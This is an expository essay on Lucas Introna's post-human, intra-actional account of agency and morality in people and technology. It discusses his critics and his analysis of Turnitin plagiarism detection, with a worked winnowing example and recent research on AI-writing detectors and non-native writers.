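# Lucas Introna's post-human intra-actional account of sociomaterial agency and morality

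## What question does Introna's chapter ask, and which view does it oppose?

In a 2014 chapter on the philosophy of technology, Lucas Introna, who studies technology and organisations at Lancaster University, asks where action comes from when people and machines act together. He answers that agency, the capacity to act or make a difference, arises from the relations in which people and machines become what they are, and belongs to neither of them.

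Introna comes to the question from ethics. People who call weapons, nuclear technology or cloning wrong usually want something to change. Those who think that technologies are neutral, and that only their use is good or bad, will want to govern the users, while those who think the fault lies in what a device allows and prevents will go to its designers. To know where to intervene, critics have to know where the morally important agency lies in a mixture of people, rules and equipment. Introna thinks the usual accounts make this look simpler than it is.

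Almost everyone accepts that artefacts, the things people make, do something, as when a kettle boils water or a computer sends an e-mail. Artefacts have agency in that thin sense, but people disagree about what kind of agency it is and where it originates. Moral agency requires more than making a difference, since a falling rock makes a difference and nobody blames it. A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong and whom they can hold responsible, which means asking that being to answer for what happened and then praising or blaming it.

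An affordance is what an artefact makes possible or easy for someone. For example, a cash machine lets customers withdraw money at midnight, but only if they can read its screen. "Sociomaterial" describes anything made up of social and material elements, such as the combination of a teacher, a marking rule and a piece of software.

### Introna's earlier studies

Introna taught information systems at the University of Pretoria and the London School of Economics before becoming professor of organisation, technology and ethics at Lancaster University, according to his Lancaster staff profile, *Professor Lucas Introna*. In much of his earlier work, he looks for politics in equipment that few people think of as political. *Shaping the web* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2007), first published in 2000, argued that search engines systematically favour some sites and exclude others, sometimes by design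 and sometimes by accident. A retrospective, *The Politics of Search* (2010), credits that study with introducing scholars to the political side of search engines.

Introna's more everyday example is the cash machine. Introna and Whittaker (2005), in *Power, cash and convenience*, list what a customer had to do at a standard machine: see and read the screen, hear the beep, remember a number, follow the steps and check the money. They cite an estimate that between 15 and 20 per cent of people have a disability that makes this difficult or impossible. One blind writer they quote had to lift her six-year-old daughter to read the screen to her, and more than once the machine returned the card because mother and daughter were too slow. The first talking machine in the United States arrived in 1999, 32 years after Barclays opened its first cash dispenser in Enfield. Getting it took a disability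 law, campaigners who won settlements from banks, and cheap speech software. But a group of semi-literate South Africans split 31 to 31 over whether they would prefer a talking machine, because users there speak so many languages and dialects.

Introna and Wood (2004), in *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance*, apply the argument to facial recognition. They call it a "silent" technology because an operator can add it to an existing camera network without anyone noticing, it needs no cooperation from the people it scans, and its makers keep most of the code secret. They also return to the cash machine. Once banks begin to close branches or charge for counter service, a small exclusion grows into what looks like a deliberate strategy, though often nobody devised it.

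Harm of that kind, which follows a pattern but has no culprit, makes the question of agency pressing for Introna. I don't think all the cases support his view, though, and the cash machine is partly evidence against it.

 A headphone socket, recorded speech and braille labels are changes of design, and they gave many blind customers access to their money.

### The 2014 volume

In *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, the collection that contains Introna's chapter, Kroes and Verbeek start from the traditional view that moral judgement applies only to agents and their acts. On that view, it makes no sense to call a gun bad, a speed bump good, or either of them neutral. The most obvious way to bring artefacts into ethics is therefore to argue that they act in some morally relevant sense.

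The editors present three chapters, beginning with Introna's, as defences of approaching technology in terms of moral agency. Allan Hanson then argues that the doer of a deed is whatever combination of humans and nonhumans the deed requires, and that responsibility belongs to the combination. Verbeek argues that human intentions and freedom take shape through connections with technology. Joseph Pitt's chapter follows and defends the opposite position. He argues that artefacts contain no values, and that too many values go into making an artefact for anyone to usefully single one out as belonging to it.

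The grouping is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that Introna considers machines moral agents. He denies that agency is an attribute of either the artefact or the human. Verbeek complains of a similar misreading, in which critics take the claim that technologies are involved in moral agency to mean that technologies are moral agents.

### Johnson on computers

Introna opposes what he calls the human-centred inter-actional account of agency. On this account, people and artefacts exist separately and then affect each other, and people are the original source of agency. This position is subtler than placing agency wholly in people or wholly in things, which Introna grants few scholars still do. His two examples of the account are an argument by the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and a school of design.

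Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from a standard philosophical account of action with five conditions:

1. There is an agent with internal mental states: beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward, bodily event.
3. The internal states cause that event.
4. The event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

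Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet the last four conditions, since a change inside the machine causes an outward event, which may switch off somebody's life support. But she thinks they fail the first. Even if the word "mental" were stretched to cover a computer's internal states, the machine would still lack an intending to act, because that comes from freedom. Johnson illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun. Only John shoots, and he differs from Jack in having freely formed an intending to act.

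One could reply that some computers are unpredictable too, since neural networks learn to behave in ways their programmers do not understand. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the respect that matters morally. That seems right, but it supports only agnosticism, and she needs a further argument for her conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents.

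The second half of her paper is less conservative than the first. She says that computers lack intendings to act but do have intentionality, meaning that they are directed at particular states of affairs. Designers give a system this intentionality by building it to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. A search engine turns typed words into a list of results because people designed it to, and it does nothing until a user types. So the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user are all at work whenever a computer system operates.

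Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded, so it would be a mistake to class it with natural hazards. Johnson extends the analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it is doing, but she thinks the case has the same structure. Their ignorance means that they have taken a risk with consequences they could not foresee.

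Johnson has a practical reason for insisting that the machine is not an agent. She worries that if people treat computers as independent moral agents, they will lose sight of the human decisions behind them, start to think of technology as developing by its own logic, and stop trying to change it. She and Introna thus want much the same thing from a theory of agency, namely help with intervention.

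### Value sensitive design

The school of design is value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout the making of a technology. It dates from the 1990s, according to the project's own summary, *About VSD*. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value broadly, as what a person or group considers important in life. They take an "interactional" position, in which design makes some values easier to support and others harder, while actual use depends on people's goals. A screwdriver, for example, turns screws and can also open a tin of paint or dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a pillow. They reject both the idea that values are simply built into a device and the idea that social forces alone supply them.

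 An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps an organisation keep its staff accountable and makes privacy difficult.

The method combines analysis of the values at stake, empirical study of the people affected, and technical study or redesign. It also covers people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Designers of medical records systems, for instance, have often considered hospitals, insurers and doctors but neglected patients, who don't use the system and have the most privacy to lose.

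A project on web browsers illustrates the method. Friedman and colleagues first broke informed consent down into criteria such as disclosure, comprehension and a real opportunity to refuse. They then examined how two leading browsers had handled cookies, the small files through which websites keep track of visitors, over five years from 1995. Some things had improved, but in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. So the team modified the Mozilla browser to list cookies in a sidebar as they arrived, with more information a click away. In trials, they found that people who face constant requests for consent grow numb and agree or refuse by rote, so they added minimal distraction to the criteria. They clearly do not think a designer can settle everything in advance.

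### Where Introna disagrees

Introna finds two central claims in the inter-actional account. The first is that sociomaterial agency is originally human, so people do things with or through technology, never the other way round. The second is that even if agency is not wholly human in origin, we ought to trace it back to humans, because only they are free and only they can answer for what they do.

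Introna accepts that societies have very good reasons to allocate responsibility to human beings, and he calls this an important requirement for organising and regulating societies. He rejects the move from that requirement to an ontology, a view of what kinds of thing exist. The need to hold people responsible does not show that free, intending humans and technical objects exist as separate kinds of thing, each complete before they interact.

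Johnson does not make this slide in her main argument, which rests on the conditions for action and does not depend on whether anyone cares about accountability. She is also further from a crude dualism than Introna's label suggests. She describes an artefact as an abstraction, something we pick out only by mentally removing it from the social practices that give it meaning. But she never treats the human being in the same way, and she defends human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious, on the ground that morality and accountability would not be coherent without it. Introna's complaint does apply to that defence. He still needs a further argument, though, because showing that a belief in freedom rests on a practical need does not show that the belief is false. On that point he mostly refers to long-running disputes, including Michel Foucault's view that intentions do not originate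 in the individual who acts on them.

The disagreement matters because the remedy for a harmful technology depends on what we think causes the harm. If the blind customer's trouble with the silent cash machine comes from bad use, the machine is sound and the bank has deployed it badly, perhaps by closing the branch next door. The remedy is then to regulate or train those who use the technology. If the trouble comes from bad design, engineers should add speech and a headphone socket, and regulators might require them to.

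Introna himself locates the problem in how the whole practice is constituted. In this case, his approach would lead us to ask how "bank customer" came to mean a sighted, literate person who serves himself from a screen, and why anyone else came to count as an exception. The machine, the branch closures and the idea of a normal customer sustain one another, so changing any of them may alter the rest in ways nobody planned. He wants investigators to expose the conditions that hold the practice together, and reformers then to work on several of them at once, including design.

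A supporter of value sensitive design could fairly answer that this only adds fees, branches and laws to the list of things to redesign, alongside the headphone socket. For his diagnosis to differ in kind, Introna has to show that customers and machines do more than influence each other, and that each becomes what it is through the relation between them. He takes this idea from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who calls it intra-action.

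## How does the intra-actional account explain agency?

Introna explains agency by combining Latour's idea that action has no single origin, Barad's idea that relations come before the things they relate, and Heidegger's explanation of how people and ordinary tools depend on each other. He thinks all three hold what he calls a co-constitutive account, on which agency comes out of the relation itself, though they agree less than that label suggests.

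### Latour and the missing origin

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and philosopher, objected to dividing the world into social and material parts and then asking how they connect. He held that people and artefacts share one history, and that purposes belong to the institutions they form together. He saw an actor less as a source of action than as a point where many other things converge.

One of Latour's examples is the speed bump, which slows drivers down only because they want to protect their cars' suspensions, a council paid for the bump, and perhaps somebody complained about speeding near a nearby school. Latour treats morality in the same way. Considerate driving past the school is partly due to the bump, and he thinks people become moral beings through such arrangements rather than being complete moral beings beforehand.

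This is a problem for anyone who wants to intervene. If we ask why the council built the bump, we find a budget, an accident report and a traffic model, each with its own makers and equipment. Introna sees a danger that following the actors will only keep moving agency somewhere else. The danger is perhaps smaller than he suggests, since accident investigators also face an endless chain of causes and stop when they reach something they can fix. But Latour doesn't explain where to stop, and Introna turns to Barad and Heidegger for help.

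### Barad and the two detectors

Barad takes her central idea from Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. In classical physics a particle always has both a position and a momentum (its mass times its velocity), and a measurement finds out what they already were. In quantum mechanics, the more definite one of them is, the less definite the other must be. Werner Heisenberg's relation expresses the limit:

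Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx is the spread in position, Δp is the spread in momentum, and ħ is a very small constant of nature. If a physicist measures a particle's position precisely, then its momentum, then its position again, the second position will not be correlated with the first.

Bohr connected this limit to the equipment. Rouse explains in *The Conceptual and Ethical Normativity of Intra-active Phenomena* that measuring position requires a detector fixed in place, while measuring momentum requires one that can move. A fixed detector provides a reference point for where the particle arrived. A movable detector recoils, which shows how hard the particle hit it, but it no longer marks a definite place. Because a detector cannot be both fixed and movable at once, Bohr concluded that it makes sense to ascribe a position to a particle only in an arrangement suited to measuring position.

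Barad goes further and says that the position belongs to the whole formed by the particle and the apparatus. She calls this whole a phenomenon, and she takes phenomena to be the basic units of reality. They are "relations without preexisting relata" (relata are the things related). Interaction requires two things that already exist, so she coins "intra-action" for a relation through which things first become distinct.

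An agential cut is the boundary that a particular arrangement draws between what measures and what is measured. The boundary can move. If a physicist uses a second instrument to examine the first, the first becomes part of what is measured. Barad identifies agency with this continual reshaping of the world, so for her agency isn't something a person or a detector could have.

### From particles to software

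Introna moves very quickly from physics to technology. He takes Barad to mean that a technology and the people who design or use it belong to one phenomenon, and that neither its social nor its technical side exists "as such" outside that relation. He then rewrites her point about boundaries to cover users, designers and materials. He doesn't argue separately that what holds for an electron and a detector also holds for a student and a word processor.

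The laptop case looks different from the electron case. On Bohr's view, an electron has no definite position until someone sets up a suitable experimental arrangement, but a laptop on a shop shelf has a definite weight and a working keyboard before anyone buys it.

Barad would deny that she is drawing an analogy between particles and people. She says she wants to understand the philosophical issues that everyone must confront because of quantum physics. But quantum physics doesn't require her conclusion. Bohr used "phenomenon" for the effects that physicists observe under given experimental conditions, and most of his readers think he took atoms and instruments to exist before they interacted. For Bohr, the experimental arrangement determines which property we can ascribe to the atom. He also insisted that experimenters cannot influence what happens in an arrangement once they have chosen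 it. Barad acknowledges that Bohr emphasized knowledge and that she is drawing an ontology out of his framework.

Barad's relations without prior relata are one option among several, because quantum mechanics has other interpretations. Bohmian mechanics, which the physicist David Bohm developed in the 1950s, reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics while giving individual particles definite positions at all times.

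Everth and Gurney (2022), in *Emergent Realities*, raise a related objection to Barad and to social research that borrows from her. They appeal to decoherence, in which a quantum system becomes entangled with the many particles around it and stops showing quantum effects. They argue that the system's properties then settle into definite values, so the indeterminacy of electrons doesn't carry over to the human scale.

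A defender of Barad can reply that decoherence explains only why large objects look separate to observers like us, and that they remain entangled. This reply requires that measurement never really collapses a quantum state into a single outcome, which is Barad's view but which physicists still dispute. Even if Barad is right, it's hard to see how this helps Introna. If everything is part of one entangled whole, a police officer is inseparable from a surveillance camera in the same sense that she is inseparable from the moon, but Introna needs a relation that the officer has with the camera in particular.

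Introna could keep the vocabulary without relying on the physics, since an idea may be useful in social research wherever it came from. He would then need a reason based on people and tools themselves to think that they constitute each other.

### Heidegger and the world of the laptop

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argues that people are already busy with something when they encounter things. They usually encounter them as being for some purpose, rather than as bare objects to which they then assign uses.

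Introna uses his own laptop as an example. He types on it to write a text, which may become a presentation, which presupposes an audience and an institution. He does all this as part of trying to be an academic. The laptop makes sense as a laptop only within this network of purposes, and he can be an academic of this kind only with texts, audiences and equipment. Heidegger calls the network a world. He calls the human way of being Dasein and characterises it as care, meaning that things matter to us because it matters to us who we are becoming.

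This lets Introna end Latour's search for agency, which moves from one actor to the next. An investigator can instead examine the world that gives all the actors their roles.

Introna draws a bolder conclusion from Heidegger's late essay on a jug. Heidegger writes that somebody had to make the jug because it is this holding vessel, not that it is a vessel because somebody made it. Introna reads this as a kind of reversal of intention, in which the potter does not originate the idea of a jug because it already comes from a world where people store and pour liquids. This seems right to the extent that nobody could intend to make a jug in a world without pouring. But the potter might still have made a taller jug or none at all, so the background that makes the intention possible doesn't replace it.

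### The surveillance camera

Introna brings these ideas together in the example of a CCTV camera on a wall. The camera gets police officers to zoom in and note suspicious behaviour, and it gets people who don't want to be seen to cover their faces or take another route. Introna says it has these effects because it appears in a world of law enforcement, where seeing at a distance already matters to some people and avoiding being seen matters to others. He therefore places the cause in neither the camera nor the people as such.

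Introna thinks the practice also shapes what it means to be a police officer or a suspect, how officers deal with suspects, and what people understand by preventing crime. Without this mutual dependence, he says, there is no camera, no police officer and no suspect. He calls the dependence ontological, meaning that it concerns what these things are, and says it must exist before any of them can affect another in the ordinary way.

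Dummy cameras support part of this. An empty plastic housing can deter a shoplifter, even though it records nothing, because the shoplifter knows what cameras are for. But it cannot give the police a picture of anyone's face, which requires a lens and a sensor no matter what cameras mean to people.

Nobody appears to have published a critique devoted to Introna's chapter, but his own example is open to an objection. A loan makes one person a creditor and another a debtor at the same moment, and neither role can exist without the other. But the two people existed before the loan and will still exist after it ends. Similarly, "suspect" and "surveillance camera" may be roles that depend on a practice, while the man and the device that fill them exist separately.

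Introna comes close to granting this when he allows that the camera might be merely a decorative object on the wall to someone with no concern about seeing or being seen. If so, the same object on the wall can be decoration to one person and surveillance equipment to another. It will also film the person who takes it for decoration, and the police may later use the recording against him. Introna could reply that the recording becomes evidence only within a practice of law enforcement. That's true, but light reaches the camera's sensor whether or not anyone is concerned about being seen.

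The strength of Introna's claim therefore depends on what he means by "as such". If he means that a camera is not a surveillance camera apart from surveillance, he is right, but this modest claim is compatible with the inter-actional account, since Johnson already says that we can identify an artefact only within social practices. If he means that the device and the officer have no separate existence at all, the example doesn't show it.

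A more interesting claim between these is that practices change the people who take part in them. An officer who spends years in a control room may come to see every street as a place where something is about to happen. This goes beyond the point about roles, and if it is true, a designer who changes the camera may also change the officer. But the claim needs evidence about actual officers, and it assumes that the same person exists before and after the change.

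### Peterson and Spahn against Verbeek

The closest published dispute concerns Verbeek. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) criticize his earlier claims that humans and technologies no longer have a separate existence and that moral agency is spread over both. They argue that the claim about existence is false if taken literally, because solar-powered satellites would continue to exist for decades if all humans suddenly died out. They also reject a more charitable reading, on which a technology includes the knowledge of how to build and run it. That knowledge would disappear with us, but so would our knowledge of Saturn, and that doesn't make humans and Saturn inseparable.

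Peterson and Spahn then consider a reading closer to Introna's position, on which technology helps constitute what counts as a subject or an object. Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan, which presents a foetus as a possible patient. Peterson and Spahn answer that this confuses the origin of a belief with its justification. The scan may explain why parents see the foetus as a patient, but it doesn't establish what the foetus is. They add that our moral opinions also depend partly on what the Pope says, and nobody infers from this that we and the Pope don't exist separately.

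The Pope is a slightly awkward example for them, because nobody can be Pope without a Catholic Church. But the man whom the cardinals elect had a life before the election, so the case is like that of the creditor and the debtor. Their distinction between origin and justification is more useful against Introna, because it separates two kinds of case that his example treats as one. Being a suspect just means that somebody suspects you, so surveillance can make someone a suspect, but it can't make him a thief in the same way, because whether he stole the coat does not depend on what the camera operator believes.

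Verbeek (2014), in *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology*, replies to a later paper by Peterson alone, as well as to other critics. Peterson had argued that a mountain affects what climbers do, yet it would be absurd to attribute intentions to the mountain. Verbeek answers that he doesn't attribute intentions to things by themselves. He thinks technologies help to shape the intentions that people form, which gives them a share in moral agency without making them moral agents. He wants to keep the distinction between humans and things while rejecting their radical separation. (Peterson and Spahn had some excuse for reading him otherwise, since they quote an earlier passage in which he says that writing technologies "have an intentionality".)

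His best evidence is again ultrasound. He says nobody developed it to change abortion practices, but once doctors could use it to detect certain conditions before birth, having a child with such a condition became a choice, even for parents who refuse the scan, because refusing is also a decision.

This reply answers the charge that Verbeek puts spirits into machines, but it doesn't fully answer the point about the mountain, which also has effects that nobody intended. He can respond that people can redesign ultrasound practice once they understand its effects, which they can't do with a mountain. He also gives little support to Introna's stronger claim, because he describes his approach as "interaction and mutual constitution", and two things can shape each other while remaining distinct.

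### Mutch and the study of organisations

Organisational researchers have had a similar argument. Like Introna, Orlikowski (2007) drew on Barad and Latour, and proposed treating materiality as constitutive of everyday life. Mutch (2013), in *Sociomateriality*, criticised the literature that followed such proposals. Carrigan (2016), in *theorising socio-materiality*, quotes his complaint that these approaches neglect "the specificity of the systems involved" and deal badly with the wider context. Mutch wants researchers to keep the social and the material apart so that they can study how each affects the other.

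Mutch had argued along these lines before, in *Concerns with mutual constitution* (2005). There he prefers the analytical dualism of the sociologist Margaret Archer to accounts based on Latour, partly because Archer's approach takes account of time. Suppose, for example, that a town installs cameras one year and its officers stop walking the streets the next. A researcher will want to know whether the cameras caused the change, but she can't ask this if she has decided in advance that cameras and policing are a single thing.

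Scott and Orlikowski, in *Sociomateriality*, object to what they call Mutch's "critique by proxy" and defend a plurality of theories, warning that ruling out new perspectives would stifle the field. Their warning is a good reason to let people try the approach, but it doesn't show that the approach can handle time and context. Faulkner and Runde find the same literature's claims about relations largely unexceptional and accept parts of the idea of agential cuts, but they doubt that things interpenetrate outside a restricted range of cases.

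None of these critics targets Introna. Mutch's charge of neglecting specific systems does not fit him well, since he examines in some detail how plagiarism-detection software works. The difficulty about time fits him better.

### How post-human is the account?

Heidegger's analysis also makes it harder to call Introna's account "post-human", though again nobody seems to have published this criticism. Introna uses the term for an account that doesn't take the human being as the starting point or the sole source of action. Yet Heidegger begins with Dasein, and things have significance in his analysis because human beings care about what they are becoming. In the CCTV example, only the officer and the pedestrian have concerns, not the camera.

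Introna can fairly say that Heidegger's human being is not the independent subject of the inter-actional account, because people find themselves in a world that they did not choose and that already gives them roles. The account is post-human in that sense, but it is still lopsided in a way that Barad would not accept. Her phenomena need not include any humans, and Rouse notes that she rejects Heidegger's human-centred view of significance. One could try to reconcile the two traditions, since *On the Dubious Merit of Ontologizing Bohr* argues that Barad too quickly dismisses the prospects for a less human-centred phenomenology. However, the paper draws on Maurice Merleau-Ponty for this phenomenology, not Heidegger.

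Rouse is a sympathetic critic of Barad who thinks she should recognise what is distinctive about human agency. He begins with one of her favourite examples, the brittlestar, a marine animal whose whole body works as a visual system. It responds to predators and can die if it responds wrongly, so things matter to it. Ocean currents, by contrast, "stop rather than die", as Rouse puts it, because they do nothing to keep themselves going.

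Humans differ from brittlestars in using language and other conceptual practices that have their own standards, so that a remark can be false as well as harmful. We can therefore ask what our way of life should become, while a brittlestar's behaviour is directed only at keeping its way of life going. Rouse denies that this difference puts humans back above nature. Our concepts belong to an environment that our ancestors built up over a long time, and other animals are not deficient for lacking them.

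Under this scheme, a camera is more like the ocean current than the brittlestar. Introna could accept that without changing much of his account, because he denies only that people are the original source of agency. But he would have to say more about what people contribute, since the officer, unlike the camera, can ask whether the street needs one.

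## What does the plagiarism-detection case show?

Introna applies his account to Turnitin, a commercial service that compares students' essays with web pages, academic articles and other students' work. When he wrote, the company reported 5,000 client institutions in 80 countries. Introna argues that Turnitin makes conditions even more unequal for students, although fairness was one argument for adopting it. According to that argument, teachers who check essays by eye tend to notice a sudden change of style, so they mostly catch weak students and people writing in a second language, whereas software applies the same test to every essay. Introna doesn't accuse Turnitin's designers of wanting to increase inequality, and he thinks most of the teachers who use it sincerely want to be fair.

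Introna analyses the case through four elements, which he presents as agential cuts. Affordances are what the word processor and the detection software make possible. Identities are ways of being someone, such as an author or a plagiarist. Practices are ways of doing something, such as writing or marking an essay, and discourses are ways of talking about it. He says he has no space to defend this choice of four. His main point is that each changes along with the others.

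### From cut and paste to plagiarism

Introna starts with the word processor. He borrows the philosopher Michael Heim's argument that people writing by hand think a sentence through before they write it down, while people at a screen write first and think as they rearrange. Cutting and pasting within a document then led to copying between documents. Consultants reuse old reports, lawyers reuse contract clauses, and good programmers reuse code on principle, so starting from scratch can look wasteful. Students do something similar when they assemble a text from copied fragments and then alter them, which the writing scholar Rebecca Moore Howard calls patch-writing.

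Students also increasingly pay for their education, and many take jobs to afford it. Introna can see why some would wonder what is wrong with paying someone to write their essays. Universities ask students to sign an agreement before their work goes into Turnitin's database, and he thinks this teaches them to see an essay as property. He connects this view of essays with students who sell theirs online and with ghostwriters who guarantee that their work will get past the software. Turnitin may have given ghostwriters a new selling point, but the trade in essays is older. In *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality* (2016), Introna himself cites a political scientist who was already writing about it in 1973.

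Introna's evidence for a change in the meaning of plagiarism is also weak. He compares Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755, which defines a plagiary as someone who steals another's "thoughts or writings", with the Oxford English Dictionary, which refers to ideas and "the expression of the ideas". He sees a shift towards exact wording, but Johnson's definition already includes writings, and the modern one still includes ideas. The software is better evidence for his point, because it can find only matching words. Someone can steal an idea without leaving any match, or leave a long match by quoting properly, so the software finds copies, which teachers then interpret as plagiarism.

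### How text matching works

Turnitin's own algorithm was proprietary. Introna therefore studied published algorithms and inferred Turnitin's behaviour from tests. One of the published algorithms is winnowing, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken introduced in *Winnowing* (2003). They illustrate it with the line "A do run run run, a do run run":

1. The program removes spaces, punctuation and capitals, which leaves adorunrunrunadorunrun.
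2. It lists every sequence of five characters: adoru, dorun, orunr and so on, 17 in all.
3. It turns each sequence into a number, called a hash, so that identical sequences always get the same number. The example contains only ten different sequences: adoru becomes 77, dorun 74, orunr 42, runru 17, unrun 98, nrunr 50, nruna 8, runad 88, unado 67 and nador 39. Several of them occur more than once, so the full list has 17 hashes.
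4. It moves a window along the list, four hashes at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the program keeps 17. The next two windows contain that same 17 and add nothing.

The program ends up keeping five hashes (17, 17, 8, 39 and 17) and their positions, which together form the document's fingerprint. If two documents share a hash, they almost certainly share the characters it was computed from.

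The method guarantees to find any shared passage of a certain length. If k is the length of each sequence and w is the number of hashes in a window, that length is

w + k − 1

which in the example is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 characters. A passage of eight characters contains four sequences of five, and these fill one window. If the passage appears in two documents, both contain an identical window, and the program keeps the same hash from each because its choice depends only on what the window holds. It may miss a shared passage of five to seven characters, and it ignores anything shorter.

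Real settings are much larger. In their experiments on web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used sequences of 50 characters and windows of 100 hashes, which guarantees a match for any shared passage of at least 149 characters, or roughly 30 English words. Someone who copied a page and replaced every eighth word would leave unbroken stretches of only about 35 letters, and a program with those settings would normally find nothing.

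Introna's tests suggest that Turnitin had a similar weakness. It detected 26 consecutive unchanged words but missed a 300-word passage in which the testers had altered about every seventh to tenth word. Changing one word, often between the seventh and the fourteenth, could hide a whole sentence. Introna attributes the importance of position to the sampling window. A simpler explanation may be that a change in the middle of a sentence leaves two short unchanged stretches, while a change at the end leaves one long one.

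### What Turnitin missed

Turnitin claimed to hold 9.5 billion web pages, and Introna cites an estimate of 11.5 billion for the whole web. That would be 82.6 per cent, though Introna mistakenly gives 83.6. He considers even this figure misleading, because much of what students copy is behind passwords, for example in academic journals.

Introna and his collaborators took 103 fragments from sources students might use, including journals, and submitted them to Turnitin. It detected 47 of them, or 45.6 per cent. In a larger trial it detected 48.4 per cent of 15,308 fragments. A fragment counted as detected if more than 24 per cent of its text matched something in the database, the threshold at which Turnitin's colour code changed from green to yellow. He does not claim that the results generalise, and the service has since grown. By the time of his 2016 article, the company claimed to have 45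 billion web pages and 130 million academic articles in its database.

He was more worried that teachers took a green score to mean that a student had not cheated. They shouldn't, because by his own threshold an essay turns yellow only when about a quarter of it matches, so a student could copy a full page of a ten-page essay and still get a green score. A teacher who opened the report would still see any matching passages the software had found, but one who looked only at the colour would not.

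### Are non-native writers caught more often?

Introna's main argument that the software is unfair starts from the observation that people stay close to a text they find hard. The psychologist Miguel Roig asked psychology professors to paraphrase one of two passages. Of those given a difficult passage from a journal, 26 per cent copied strings of five or more words without quotation marks, compared with 3 per cent of those given an easy passage from an introductory textbook. If professors do this in their own discipline, Introna reasons, students writing in a second language will do it more, for fear of losing the meaning. They also have fewer words to disguise what they copy. Since the software looks for long unbroken passages, it should catch these students more often than native speakers who copy just as much.

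This is plausible, but Introna doesn't compare detection rates for native and non-native students, which he would need to do to support his claim. Roig's study can't replace that comparison, because its subjects were professors and a string of five words is far shorter than the 26 words that Turnitin recognised. In the 2016 article, Introna is more cautious and calls disproportionate detection of non-native speakers a "potential outcome".

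The claim that Turnitin makes things worse also requires comparing it with teachers working alone, because Introna accepts that they too catch non-native writers most often. A researcher could settle this by giving teachers and the software the same essays by native and non-native writers, each with a known amount of copied text.

Later tests support one step of the argument, that rewording helps copiers escape detection. *Testing of support tools for plagiarism detection* (2020) reports a trial of 15 text-matching systems in eight languages by members of the European Network for Academic Integrity. The testers prepared documents that combined straight copying, synonym replacement and paraphrase, and added original documents to check for false alarms. The systems missed some of the plagiarism and sometimes flagged innocent text. They also did worse on synonyms and paraphrase than on straight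 copying, according to the results in HTW Berlin's *Similarity Texter*. However, the trial didn't compare groups of students. It also left out restricted-access sources, the kind of material Introna had found Turnitin to lack, because the testers agreed with a rival vendor that Turnitin's exclusive access to publishers' databases gave it an unfair advantage.

### AI-writing detectors

Much of the recent argument about software and non-native writers concerns AI-writing detectors rather than text matchers. A text matcher shows the teacher a source to compare with the essay, whereas a detector estimates whether a language model produced the text. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector cannot cite evidence anyone could check.

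In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) revisit the best-known evidence of bias, a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3 per cent of the Chinese students' essays as AI writing, compared with 5.1 per cent of the American ones. The suspected cause is perplexity, a measure of how difficult each word is for a language model to predict. Text by writers with a small vocabulary tends to have low perplexity, as does text generated by language models.

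The two groups also differed in age and task, but Liang's team ran another test, which is reprinted in a 2025 thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. False alarms fell significantly when the team had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the Chinese students' essays sound more native, and rose when it simplified the American essays. So the detectors were reacting to word choice, and were more likely to classify the Chinese students' essays as human-written after an AI had edited them.

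Newer results are mixed. Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech, whose grammatical mistakes made their essays harder to predict than those of native speakers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) examined 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of English, each paired with a version edited by a native speaker. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent and lowered another's from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent. The study included no manuscripts by native writers, so it can't measure a gap between the groups.

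Some commercial AI detectors make few mistakes overall. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled admissions essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", though false alarms were more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. Turnitin, which now sells an AI detector too, has reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

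Even a modest error rate can lead to injustice when universities use AI detectors carelessly. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, describes a student in England who explained to a misconduct panel that, as a non-native speaker, they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel took this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The higher-education ombudsman partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's AI detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

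None of this fills the gap in Introna's evidence, because plagiarism detectors and AI detectors are unfair in different ways. A non-native speaker with a high matching score has usually submitted somebody else's words and can complain mainly that more fluent copiers were not caught, while a student whom an AI detector flags by mistake may have done nothing wrong.

### Disclosive archaeology

Introna offers the Turnitin case as an example of disclosive archaeology. This is part of his disclosive ethics, in which he tries to expose the hidden conditions under which a technology comes to have moral and political effects. He takes the word "archaeology" from Foucault, who used it for an inquiry into what makes a body of knowledge possible, and applies it to what makes a form of sociomaterial agency possible.

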